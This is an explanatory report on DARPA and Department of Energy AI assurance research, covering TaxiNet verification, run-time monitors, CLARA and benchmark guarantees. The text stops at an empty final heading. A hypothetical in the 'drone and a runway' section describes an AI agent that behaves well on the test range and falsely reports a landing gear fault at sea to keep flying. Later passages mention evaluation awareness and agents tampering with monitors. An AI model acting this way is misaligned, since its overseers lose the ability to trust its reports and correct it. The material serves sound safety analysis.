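# DARPA and Department of Energy Programs on AI Assurance and Trustworthy AI

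## The two agencies and the two ideas of AI safety

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the US Department of Energy (DOE) fund research intended to make artificial intelligence dependable enough for military, nuclear and scientific work. DARPA looks for new technology for the armed forces. DOE maintains the country's nuclear weapons, oversees the national laboratories and funds much of the country's research in the physical sciences. Much of the two agencies' AI research falls under AI assurance, which means producing evidence, before and during use, that an AI system will do what it should within stated conditions.

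Much of the work on AI alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues what the people responsible for it intend, is motivated by a different worry. Researchers fear that a very capable system might pursue something else and that nobody could correct the problem afterwards. Officials use words like "trustworthy" and "control" for both concerns, so a program's title is not a reliable sign of which one the program addresses.

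Some of the names have changed recently. DARPA's parent, the Department of Defense, now goes by the Department of War. DARPA (2026) announced on May 20 that its Information Innovation Office had become the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), a name from the agency's early decades. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates commercial models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* on its home page. The new title is consistent with a September 2026 executive order directing agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", which Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

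### How DARPA works

The US government set up DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet Union's Sputnik satellite. It kept the agency separate from the research organizations of the Army, Navy and Air Force, which left it free to pursue ideas that no service had asked for. DARPA puts its enacted budget for fiscal 2026 at $4.322 billion and the president's request for 2027 at $5.039 billion. It has no laboratories of its own and pays outsiders, whom it calls performers, to do the research. Companies did 62% of this research by value in fiscal 2020, universities did 18%, and federal laboratories, nonprofits and a few foreign groups did the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021).

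About 100 program managers decide most of what DARPA does. They come from universities and companies and usually stay three to five years, and roughly a quarter leave each year. A program manager at the National Science Foundation generally inherits a program and funds the proposals that a review panel ranks highest. A DARPA manager invents the program, may skip peer review, and can end a project that isn't working, though the office director and the agency's director have to agree. Windham, in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, calls the process mostly "bottom-up", with directors naming broad areas and managers proposing what to do in them. A run of DARPA programs on AI safety may therefore reflect the interests of successive managers more than a settled doctrine.

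Before a DARPA program starts, its proposer answers the eight questions of the *Heilmeier Catechism*, drawn up by George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. The questions cover the limits of current practice, what is new in the approach, the risks, the cost and the time. The last is what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success. Managers then set milestones in advance and decide whether to continue funding based on progress toward them. In effect, each program tests the hypothesis that a new approach can do something current practice can't, with a deadline and a score.

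The call for proposals usually splits the work into technical areas. Granted AI's *Responding to a DARPA BAA*, a vendor's guide for applicants, notes that these have their own objectives and sometimes their own evaluation teams. In an AI program, one area might cover the method and another the tests it must pass. DARPA also funds smaller projects called AI Explorations, which aim to start within three months of an announcement and to establish within 18 months of the award whether an idea is feasible.

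This arrangement is good for finding out quickly whether something can work, but less good for retaining what was learned. DARPA's *Our Research*, an archived page from 2016, warned that the people behind finished programs "may no longer be available to answer questions about their work". The Congressional Research Service reports a related complaint that turnover leads the agency to fund the same thing twice.

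The other weak point is handing work over to users, which DARPA calls transition. DARPA funds basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, but not the later stages, in which engineers build full prototypes and develop a system for service. A military service or a company has to take over at that point, so a method for making AI safer can pass its final evaluation and never reach a fielded system. Sometimes the services are reluctant, as when the Air Force at first resisted investing in stealth aircraft. It is hard to say how often transition succeeds, because the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has found DARPA's records on the subject inconsistent.

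### AI Next and AI Forward

The large sums that DARPA quotes for AI cover much more than safety. DARPA invested more than $2 billion from 2018 through its AI Next campaign to advance AI for national security, according to its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. The money funded techniques ranging from symbolic reasoning to statistical machine learning, and "explanation and assurance" was one of the areas listed.

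Its successor, AI Forward, focused on trustworthiness. DARPA opened it with two workshops in the summer of 2023, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government suggested new directions. The agency named three lines of research: theory that would establish the limits of what a given system can do, engineering that would make systems work as intended outside the laboratory, and teamwork between people and machines. DARPA used "trustworthy" to mean technology that operates reliably, interacts appropriately with people and meets national needs ethically. It didn't mention systems with goals of their own in that description, though theory about a system's limits could well apply to them.

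DARPA has also said that about 70% of its programs use AI. Matt Turek, then deputy director of the office now called IPTO, gave the figure on March 27, 2024. He was counting AI, machine learning and autonomy "in some form or another", according to the Department of Defense's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust* (2024), so a program that uses a neural network to design a new material would count. The figure reflects how much DARPA depends on AI working, but is very little help in estimating how much it spends on testing whether AI works.

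### How the Department of Energy differs

Unlike DARPA, which runs temporary programs, DOE has permanent institutions. AIP's *DOE National Laboratories* notes that the department's 17 national laboratories grew out of Second World War research and that contractors operate most of them. Each laboratory answers to a steward office in the department. In 2020 the Office of Science, the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences, oversaw ten. Los Alamos, which dates from the wartime atomic bomb project, and Lawrence Livermore, founded in 1952, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation.

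NNSA and the Office of Science both have much larger budgets than DARPA. For fiscal 2026, NNSA has $25.4 billion and Science has $8.25 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026). For 2027, the administration asked to raise NNSA to $32.8 billion, cut Science to $7.14 billion, and give $1.2 billion to a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The new office would coordinate the department's AI research, including the Genesis Mission, its effort to speed up science with AI. (DOE abbreviates the office as AIQ, which is also DARPA's short name for an unrelated program, AI Quantified.) Most of this money goes to warheads, reactors, instruments and buildings, and only a small fraction goes to AI safety.

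The Department of Energy's contributions to AI safety are mostly resources it already had, including computing. Its *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists two exascale supercomputers that outside scientists can apply to use, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. "Exascale" means at least a billion billion calculations a second.

The other is secret knowledge. Judging whether a chatbot's answer about bomb design is dangerous requires knowing whether the answer is right, and few people outside the weapons laboratories can lawfully know that. NNSA also has a standing duty that covers this hazard. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* lists keeping nuclear materials "or expertise" away from terrorists and adversaries among the agency's priorities. DOE could therefore take up one kind of AI hazard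 without adopting any theory of alignment.

### A drone and a runway

Reliability engineering is the discipline of estimating and lowering the rate at which a system fails to perform its specified function. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft that finds its runway by camera mistakes a shining taxiway for the runway on a wet evening and lands there. To make this less likely, engineers collect more pictures of wet tarmac, add a second sensor, have the aircraft climb away when the two sensors disagree, and then measure how often it still fails.

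If each landing fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successful landings in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 landings without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, provided that future landings resemble the tested ones.

Now suppose an AI agent, a system that chooses its own steps toward a goal, flies the aircraft and recognizes the runway perfectly every time. Its training rewarded hours of useful surveillance, and it learned the goal of staying in the air. On the test range, where a late landing ends the exercise and lowers its score, it lands on time. Out at sea, with a poor radio link to its operators, it reports a false landing gear fault and keeps flying. Even 3,000 clean landings on the range would be weak evidence of what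 it will do at sea, because the agent itself behaves differently in the two settings.

A reliability engineer could fairly reply that this is one more failure to perform the specified function, and that better tests would catch it. That is true if the agent also misbehaves on the test range, but the argument weakens as the agent gets better at telling tests from real use.

Catastrophic misalignment occurs when a capable AI system pursues unintended goals in ways that cause very large or irreversible harm. It requires enough power to cause such harm as well as a wrong goal. The system would need, for example, to control a whole fleet of drones or be able to keep its operators from correcting it. A single drone that ignored commands would eventually run out of fuel. Large harm alone does not make a failure catastrophic misalignment, because a missile-warning system that mistook sunlight on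 clouds for a launch could help start a war without pursuing any goal.

### Five questions to ask of a program

Official terms don't show which of these two kinds a program is. DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office* promises to mitigate "misalignment of machine actions and human interests" but doesn't define the phrase. *Frontier AI for National Security*, a slide deck from August 2026 (Marge, 2026), describes "AI control" as "ensuring reliable performance", while alignment researchers mostly use the term for keeping a system from doing harm even if it is trying to. It is more useful to ask what a program would do about the two aircraft.

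1. What harm do its documents name? A missed landing or a wrong target is a failure of function. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system, belongs to the other idea. Some work names neither. NIST points CAISI toward "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and there the usual fear is of people misusing a model that works as designed.

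2. Can the system itself be the adversary? Ordinary engineering contends with weather and wear. Security research adds a hostile person: adversarial robustness means a system's keeping its intended performance while someone deliberately attacks it. In both, the AI is on the defenders' side. Research on catastrophic misalignment has to allow for a model that works against its own testers, perhaps by recognizing a test and behaving well until it is over, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

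3. Do the tests measure average or worst cases? If situation *x* comes up with probability *p*(*x*) and causes a loss *L*(*x*), the average loss is the sum of *p*(*x*)*L*(*x*) over all situations. The worst case is the largest *L*(*x*) in some permitted set, however rare. A landing system that fails once in a million approaches has a superb average, which is no comfort if an enemy knows how to paint the runway that sets the failure off. Worst-case results have a gap of their own, since they cover only the situations that somebody thought to put in the set.

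4. Does the method count on recovery after a failure? Reliability usually improves by way of wreckage. DARPA's own habits are of this sort: in 2011 its Falcon Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2 exploded nine minutes into a planned 30-minute flight, by the Congressional Research Service's account, and the program ended that year. The agency treats such losses as the price of ambition. That attitude makes sense where people can study the debris and try again, and it fails if the first serious accident also takes away their power to correct the system.

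5. Can the result stop a deployment? DARPA can end a project that misses its milestones, but that stops only the research. The military services decide what to field, companies decide what to release, and CAISI works with developers through voluntary agreements. With an ordinary defect this may be tolerable, because the defect will turn up again and somebody can fix it then. A harm that nobody can undo needs a test with the authority to hold the system back beforehand.

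## Assurance for systems that learn: Assured Autonomy, ANSR and CLARA

Aviation has strict rules for checking software before it flies, but they don't work on neural networks. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements call for and nothing else. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that no test exercised, which may do something the requirements don't call for. According to Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the aim is to show that the software won't behave unexpectedly.

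This method does not work for a trained network because the network's behavior comes from millions of numerical weights rather than from lines someone wrote, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Tests can also easily exercise all of a network's code, so full coverage shows very little about how the network will handle a new image. The training data are the nearest thing to a specification, and *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists judging whether they are complete as an unsolved problem.

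Testing systems enough to establish their safety is also impractical. Sandeep Neema, who managed DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, cited an estimate that it would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion to establish the safety of self-driving cars by driving them. Simulation is cheaper, but DARPA (2017) warned that it gives little confidence about rare events with severe consequences.

### Evidence with conditions attached

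DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017 and planned it as a 48-month program. In *Assured Autonomy*, Neema (2017) defined an assurance case as a chain of reasoning that establishes a claim from given evidence. The claim might be that an aircraft will stay on the runway. Engineers divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test or proof to support.

Evidence about a system that learns holds only under certain conditions. A proof about a network in clear morning light may not hold at dusk, so engineers have only a conditional guarantee, such as "if the images look like these, the aircraft stays on the runway". Neema's plan was to prove as much as possible at design time, then have a monitor check during operation whether the condition held. When it failed, a guard would step in, and the assurance case would change to reflect the weaker evidence.

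The targets were ambitious, though Neema offered them as illustrations. By the final phase, verification was to handle systems with 100 dimensions and four to six learned components. Monitoring was to use no more than 10% of a system's resources. Physical trials were to fall to a thousandth of the usual 10,000 to 100,000.

### Looking for failures in TaxiNet

Boeing built an experimental taxiing system called TaxiNet for the program. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centerline and how far its heading is off. A conventional controller turns those two estimates into a steering command.

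Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) expresses this as a formula that software can check, |*p*(*t*)| ≤ 1.5 throughout the run, where *p*(*t*) is the distance from the centerline in meters at time *t*. In the many tests where the aircraft started up to 8 meters off the line, it had 10 seconds to come within the limit and then had to stay there.

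Boeing didn't tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training. The testers described a range of ordinary conditions (time of day, cloud, rain, starting position and heading), and their software drew cases from it and ran each one for 30 seconds in a flight simulator. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway.

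The system did badly in the early morning and where another runway crossed its own and interrupted the painted markings. On cloudless afternoons, its performance fluctuated as the aircraft's shadow moved across the image. The fluctuations disappeared when the team turned off shadows in the simulator. When the team replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, the aircraft passed every case it had failed, so the steering controller was not at fault.

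Retraining on new images raised the pass rate to 82%. A training set weighted toward the trouble spots raised it to 86%, and only 0.5% of runs left the runway. But the network trained on that set did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues considered a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, but noted that TaxiNet was a prototype not intended for deployment.

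### What a proof about images covers

A search like this can find failures but can't show that none remain. That requires a proof, and someone has to specify the set of inputs the proof covers. For a camera, the set would be every image that looks like a runway, and nobody knows how to define that set in terms of pixels.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem for a smaller taxiing network in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. NASA and the National Science Foundation, not DARPA, supported the work.

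1. Reduce each image to 8 × 16 gray pixels, or 128 numbers.
2. Train a second network, a generator, to produce such images from four numbers: the aircraft's position *p*, its heading error *θ*, and two more that stand for variation such as how visible the centerline dashes are.
3. Join the generator to the taxiing network. The combined network takes four inputs instead of 128 and returns estimates of *p* and *θ*, from which the controller computes the steering angle −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*.
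4. Divide all positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, use a verification tool to bound the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause.
5. From those bounds and the equations of motion, work out every cell the aircraft could reach next.
6. Set *F*(*c*) = 1 for each cell *c* that lies off the runway. For every other cell, let *F*(*c*) be the largest value of *F* among the cells reachable from it. Wherever *F*(*c*) = 0, the aircraft can't leave the runway.

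The calculation overestimates by design where the aircraft can go, so a 1 means only that the result is inconclusive. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as the initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight, it settles near the center within 16 seconds and stays there.

These results hold for images that the generator can produce. Its training set was 10,000 simulated pictures of one 200-meter stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. Images at the edges of the generator's range had odd artifacts, so the researchers narrowed the range before running the proof. They also measured how close the generator came to each training image. That check is sensible, but it can't account for conditions missing from the training set. For example, if no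 training picture contains a strong shadow, the proof may not cover images that do.

Much of the camera's detail was also lost. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) gives the original images as 200 × 360 pixels in color. The result was sensitive to image quality as well. *SAVER* (2024) describes a sampling test with the same type of aircraft, runway and steering rule, but with random noise added to every pixel. Starting 5 meters off the line, the aircraft had less than a 90% chance of being within 1 meter of it after taxiing 100 meters. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerned clean images and a looser requirement, but it indicates how much depends on the description of the camera. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) identifies the camera and the network itself as the main modeling challenges.

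### Monitors, fallbacks and the running case

Since no proof covered every image, the program also needed safeguards during operation. Engineers at Collins Aerospace, one of the performers, put the taxiing network inside a run-time assurance architecture. The network steers, separate monitors estimate the aircraft's position, and a contingency manager can slow or stop the aircraft.

One monitor uses GPS, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and a third uses inertial sensors. A fourth checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data. Cofer's team tested the monitors with a network they had deliberately made poor by training it only on morning images. In a simulation set at four in the afternoon, the monitors detected the problem and intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

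The assurance case for this design has roughly the following shape.

- Main claim: the network will not cause the aircraft to leave the runway.
  - The position estimate is sound. Support: the monitors use different sensors, and a selector picks the one with the highest confidence.
  - The selector and the contingency manager work correctly. Support: a tool generated both from formal specifications, with a proof.
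  - Slowing or halting keeps the aircraft on the pavement. Support: braking data and a prediction of where it will come to rest.

The approach is attractive because none of these supporting claims requires the network to perform well. The network may still behave unexpectedly, but that shouldn't affect safety. Cofer questioned whether engineers can always find monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. The backup can stop the aircraft on a runway but not in the air, so for a later demonstration of collision avoidance, the Collins team used a second flight planner as the backup and compared the two planners' predicted paths.

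A written assurance case doesn't change with operating conditions such as cloud cover. With program funding, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, calculated the probability that one claim in an assurance case was true and updated it as the aircraft moved. The claim was that the aircraft was within 2 meters of the centerline, a limit that came from professional pilots. A statistical model computed the probability for the present and up to two seconds ahead, using the camera image, the network's estimates, the aircraft's recent position and the output of a detector for unfamiliar images.

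The system treated the claim as false if the probability of being outside the limit reached 30%. It would then continue, slow down or stop, depending on the risk of running off the side. The team chose the 30% threshold using engineering judgment, balancing the danger of an overrun against the nuisance of stopping too often, and did not derive it from a required accident rate.

Asaadi and colleagues took a network trained only in clear weather and tested it on an overcast runway at 12:15 p.m. The network alone recognized about 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was outside the limit. Their model caught 99%, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was inside the limit. The model had learned from about 37,000 images from the simulator used in the test, so the result is weak evidence about real cameras. The written argument would change only between missions,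 because people have to read it. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) later proposed using safety measurements from operation to revise the risk model behind an assurance case.

By 2023, Cofer thought certification was within reach for small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. Networks that process images could not yet meet the same certification objectives. Assured Autonomy had therefore made more progress in containing a vision network than in proving it correct.

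### ANSR: reasoning inside the learner

In its solicitation for the next program, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with better verification tools, monitors and assurance cases, but it also identified two remaining problems. The only remedy for a defect found in a network was retraining, which might not work. And a system that kept falling back on its backup couldn't finish its mission. For example, a drone that turns for home whenever it sees an unfamiliar shadow is safe but not reliable.

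ANSR changes how the system learns. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until they fit the data, regardless of what produced the patterns in it. In the scheme that DARPA sketched, training alternates between adjusting the weights and searching for a symbolic part, a combination of equations, rules or small programs that would reproduce the same data. It then scores the two parts together and repeats the cycle until the symbolic part stops changing. The result should be easier to check, because part of it consists of statements that people can read and software can verify. DARPA pointed to an earlier experiment in which a system learned its policy as a small program and avoided crashes even in surroundings it hadn't seen.

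The solicitation also criticized industry for relying on ever larger models, a trend it called unsustainable. That forecast has held up poorly, since larger models kept improving. The agency also objected, independently of that forecast, that many military systems have little data and computing power and must work in places where nobody could train them.

DARPA defined a trustworthy system as one that withstands natural and hostile disturbances, has an assurance framework that weighs different kinds of evidence, and is predictable with respect to some specification. In the planned test, an uncrewed aircraft flies a reconnaissance mission over a dense city. It also carries a payload for acting on targets, and a human supervises the payload's use. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the teams and describes three phases, from game environments to a live exercise at military facilities.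 SRI International, which works on both the algorithms and the assurance methods, reports its own funding as $5.4 million in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*.

### CLARA: a proof with every answer

CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) takes the same idea further into basic research. ANSR is working toward one demanding mission, while CLARA seeks a general method for building large systems out of many learning and reasoning parts. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, program manager Grosof (2026) defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability". Verifiability here means that software automatically proves the system's outputs correct, and explainability means that a person who isn't a logician can follow the proof and edit the knowledge behind it.

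A CLARA system would produce a proof with each answer, showing which rules and facts led to it. The taxiing proof, by contrast, covered all the states in a region before the aircraft moved. Grosof's model for CLARA is a 2015 pilot project in which a rule-based program checked compliance with a US banking regulation. Users could trace any conclusion to the line that led to it.

General logical reasoning, however, can take impossibly long. Suppose a system has to track 600 statements, each true or false. A table of the probability of every combination would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, separate tables for each group need only 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 entries in total. CLARA's researchers are to look for structure like this, and the program requires computing time to grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

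The work has two technical areas. Teams in the first develop the combined methods and write open-source software for them. Teams in the second build a library that lets the different methods work together. In the first phase, a method must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning, be fully verifiable, and make no more errors than the best existing system. The second phase adds another kind of machine learning and applies the time limit to training as well.

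CLARA projects can receive up to $2 million each over 15 months plus an optional nine, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. That is a small sum for a program intended to change how industry builds AI. In an amendment to the solicitation, DARPA (2026) set a target award date of June 16, 2026 and an expected start date of June 22.

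DARPA criticizes companies for attaching reasoning programs to large language models as an afterthought. Its *CLARA* (2026) describes this "tack-on" approach to safeguards as limited in important ways. In such a design, the model typically sends a request to an outside reasoner, while its own training and inference stay the same. CLARA aims to make logic part of both. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) explains that language models are still eligible because they are a type of neural network on the program's list.

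The criticism is hard to reconcile with Assured Autonomy, whose best protection was attached from outside. An external monitor works even if nobody understands the network, as long as every important action passes through it. But it can usually do little more than block an action or hand over control, whereas logic inside the model could improve each decision. For a model that might work against its overseers, the external monitor seems safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on training having gone well.

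### When the property can't be written down

All these guarantees require someone to state a property first, such as staying within a set distance of a centerline. That is harder for the surveillance drone that learned to stay in the air and reported a false fault to avoid landing. Its operators would like a proof that the agent has good intentions, but a verifier needs a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and good intentions can't be stated in those terms.

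They could still prove that the aircraft would follow a useful rule, such as heading for home within a minute of a recall order or as soon as its fuel falls below a set level. A monitor with its own radio and fuel gauge could check this, and a simple autopilot could take over if the agent broke the rule, whatever the agent's goals. Run-time assurance is therefore a partial answer to misaligned goals as well as to faulty vision, although its designers had faulty vision in mind.

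It stops being an answer when the agent can tamper with the monitor, or when the harm is one that nobody thought to prohibit. A detector of unfamiliar images wouldn't help with the drone, which may misbehave while looking at perfectly familiar sea. Many agents also have no equivalent of a runway on which to stop. If an agent writes software or advises a commander, it is hard to say what simple, verified controller should take over, or what the monitor should measure. (A later DARPA program, AI Quantified, looks for statistical guarantees about models of this more general kind.)

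The program managers would probably reply that they never set out to prove intentions. Neema wanted evidence that a system meets "explicitly stated functional and safety goals". Alvaro Velasquez, who managed ANSR when DARPA chose its teams, described trust as confidence that a system can perform an "underspecified task", thereby conceding that the specification will have gaps. Grosof lists "robustly follows intent" only as a potential future benefit of CLARA. To achieve this, he would have people write their intentions as rules, prove that each decision follows those rules, and correct the faulty line when a decision turns out badly.

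This is a good reply where written rules already exist, as in banking or the rules of engagement, and where there is time to correct a bad decision. Even there, a proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. One of Grosof's examples is a guardrail against attacking a target too close to a school bus. If the vision network misses the bus, the system can produce a valid proof that the strike is allowed.

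A prospective applicant asked DARPA how probable the presence of terrorists would have to be in this example before an attack could include a school bus. The agency replied that CLARA systems should attach probabilities to their conclusions and indicate how far to trust those probabilities. It didn't name a threshold. Commanders and lawyers ought to set that number, not engineers, but the moral judgment then becomes an assumption in the proof.

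## Mathematical guarantees of what a model can do: AI Quantified

A taxiing network has a single task with a limit that engineers can state, but a general-purpose language model has thousands of uses. Evaluators therefore mostly judge it by counting its correct answers to a set of questions, called a benchmark. DARPA's AI Quantified program (AIQ), solicited in June 2024, is about what such a score implies about how a model will do on questions that nobody has asked yet. Its manager is Patrick Shafto, a mathematician at Rutgers University who joined DARPA in 2023, according to ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026).

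The program tests the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modeling, can guarantee an AI system's capabilities, including when they will or won't appear and why (DARPA, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*). DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) compares this with the mathematics behind bridges and jets. The comparison is slightly overstated, because AIQ's researchers still have to find an equivalent of the well-tested theory of materials that bridge designers use.

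One reason for optimism is that abilities that seem to appear suddenly may be predictable. DARPA's solicitation *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) cites research that attributes the apparent jumps to poor scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right independently with probability *d*, and the test gives credit only for complete answers. The expected score is then *d*¹⁰, which is 0.1% when *d* is 0.5, 35% when it is 0.9 and 90% when it is 0.99. Someone who tracked *d* could have predicted the jump, although it is still real for a user who needs all ten digits.

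### Three levels, from one question to a choice of model

Suppose an army wants a language model to read a convoy's written orders and work out how much fuel it needs.

At the level of a specific problem, the model gets one question, such as how much fuel 12 trucks need to drive 300 kilometers each at half a liter per kilometer. Ordinary testing only checks whether the model answers 1,800 liters, but AIQ's researchers also want to know whether it would be right about 13 trucks, or about the same question in other words. One tool DARPA suggested is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If the correct answer scores higher than the next-best answer by a margin *m*, and that margin can shrink by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs, then one test shows that the answer can't change within a distance of *m*/*L*. Distance between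 sentences is hard to measure, though, because two sentences can mean the same thing and affect the network very differently.

One class of problems might be fuel calculations, which combine skills such as finding the right vehicles in a table, converting units and multiplying. If the model got these steps right 99%, 98% and 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would solve about 94% of the problems. But errors may well depend on one another, so researchers need a theory of how skills combine.

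For natural classes of problems, DARPA asks the reverse question of which model or network design will best handle a given class. The agency's example was whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available models, would be better at logical reasoning. Ideally, the theory would provide the answer before anyone paid to train the model.

### Theory teams and evaluation teams

DARPA split the work between theory teams, which derive mathematical results and write software to demonstrate them, and evaluation teams, which test those results at scale. No organization may belong to both, so theorists don't test their own results. The program has two 18-month phases. The first covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and the choice of architecture.

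At the level of specific problems, a theory team gets some of a model's test results and has to predict others to within 5%. That standard is useful for choosing between models but far too loose for safety-critical work. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, a prediction of 95% would pass, even though it implies one failure in 20 when the true rate is one in 1,000.

Kitware, a software company, has a $3.7 million contract to work on evaluation, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). It is building MAGNET (Mathematical Assurance of Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit), which tests claims about models, whereas most evaluation software measures the models themselves. A theorist fills in an "evaluation card" with a claim and its assumptions, and the software runs experiments to see whether the claim holds. For the convoy model, the claim might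 be that rewording an order without changing its quantities will leave accuracy within 5% of the original score. The software would then try many rewordings on several models.

*MAGNET*, a paper for a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, describes a prototype of the toolkit. Kitware also plans to generate difficult questions unlike those a model usually handles, which is sensible because easy questions alone are a weak test of a theory. Even so, experiments can refute a claim about all possible rewordings but can't prove it.

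### What 3,000 clean trials support

Under certain conditions, testing can provide a guarantee without any theory of how a model works. As with the drone's landings, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 trials, that bound is about one in 1,000.

The 95% means that the method gives too low a bound at most 5% of the time. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials would pass 3,000 trials in a row just under 5% of the time. If a developer tested 20 versions with this failure rate, about one would pass by luck, so releasing whichever version passes would undermine the guarantee. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or one in 630. Supporting a limit of one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure.

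The calculation also requires test questions to come from the same population as the questions in real use. Aiyer, Moran and Saho (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, explain that under this condition a classifier's test error reliably approximates its true error, given enough data. Models that generate text are harder to evaluate because it is often unclear what to count as an error. A summary of the convoy's orders, for example, has no single right answer the way a fuel calculation does.

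The bound can fail when the orders in use differ from those in testing. Suppose the convoy model makes no mistakes on ordinary orders but fails on 4% of those that mix gallons and liters. Mixed orders make up 1% of the test questions, so the failure rate in testing is 0.04%, and the model has a 30% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. The army then joins an exercise with an ally, and half its orders mix units. The same model now fails on 2% of orders, 20 times the limit that the tests seemed to support.

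Engineers can allow for a shift like this if they know how large it is. If no kind of question is more than *w* times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most *w* times the rate in testing. Mixed orders became 50 times as common, so the bound becomes 50 × 3/*n*, and the army would need 150,000 trials without a failure to support a limit of one in 1,000. If some kind of question never came up in testing, *w* is infinite and no number of trials is enough. Engineers then need some reason to think the model treats the new questions like the old ones, which AIQ's theorists are supposed to provide.

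### Changing only the words

A change of wording alone can make a model's test results differ from its results in real use. With AIQ funding, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They took questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and had a language model reword each question in several ways. They dropped rewordings that were too close to the original and used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. Then they put all the versions to 13 models, with randomness in the models' answers switched off.

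Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but answers to individual questions were much less stable. On up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original version differed from the most common grade across all versions. Up to 47% of sets of equivalent questions produced conflicting results.

Some of these changes were less serious than a switch from right to wrong. GPT-3.5's grades differed on 21.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, one of the factual benchmarks, but it answered only 9.1% of the original questions correctly and was correct by majority vote on 6.8%. It was therefore correct by either measure on at most 15.9% of the questions, so the other changes must have been between a wrong answer and no attempt.

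The mathematics results are more worrying for anyone relying on a test score. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of a set of school math problems right in their original wording and 89.7% on average across the versions. Its failure rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%, a factor of 1.7, though the rewording was meant to leave the mathematics unchanged. Faulty rewordings may explain part of the rise. When people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions, agreement that the two were equivalent ranged from 92% to 98% across the benchmarks. But stricter checks didn't change the conclusions. The 13 models tested are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the effect may be smaller now.

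Adding questions doesn't help much if they all test the same ability. *Certifiable Evaluation*, a theoretical paper on the same problem, treats a score as the match between a model's abilities and a task's demands, plus some noise. Suppose a test draws equally on reading and arithmetic. One model rates 0.9 for reading and 0.3 for arithmetic, and a second has the opposite ratings. Both score 0.6 on the test, but on pure arithmetic the first would score 0.3 and the second 0.9. The paper proves that if scores depend on *r* separate abilities, a benchmark with fewer than *r* tasks can't support any useful guarantee about a new task. To apply the theorem to a language model, an evaluator would first have to estimate *r*.

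### Predicting a score from a few answers

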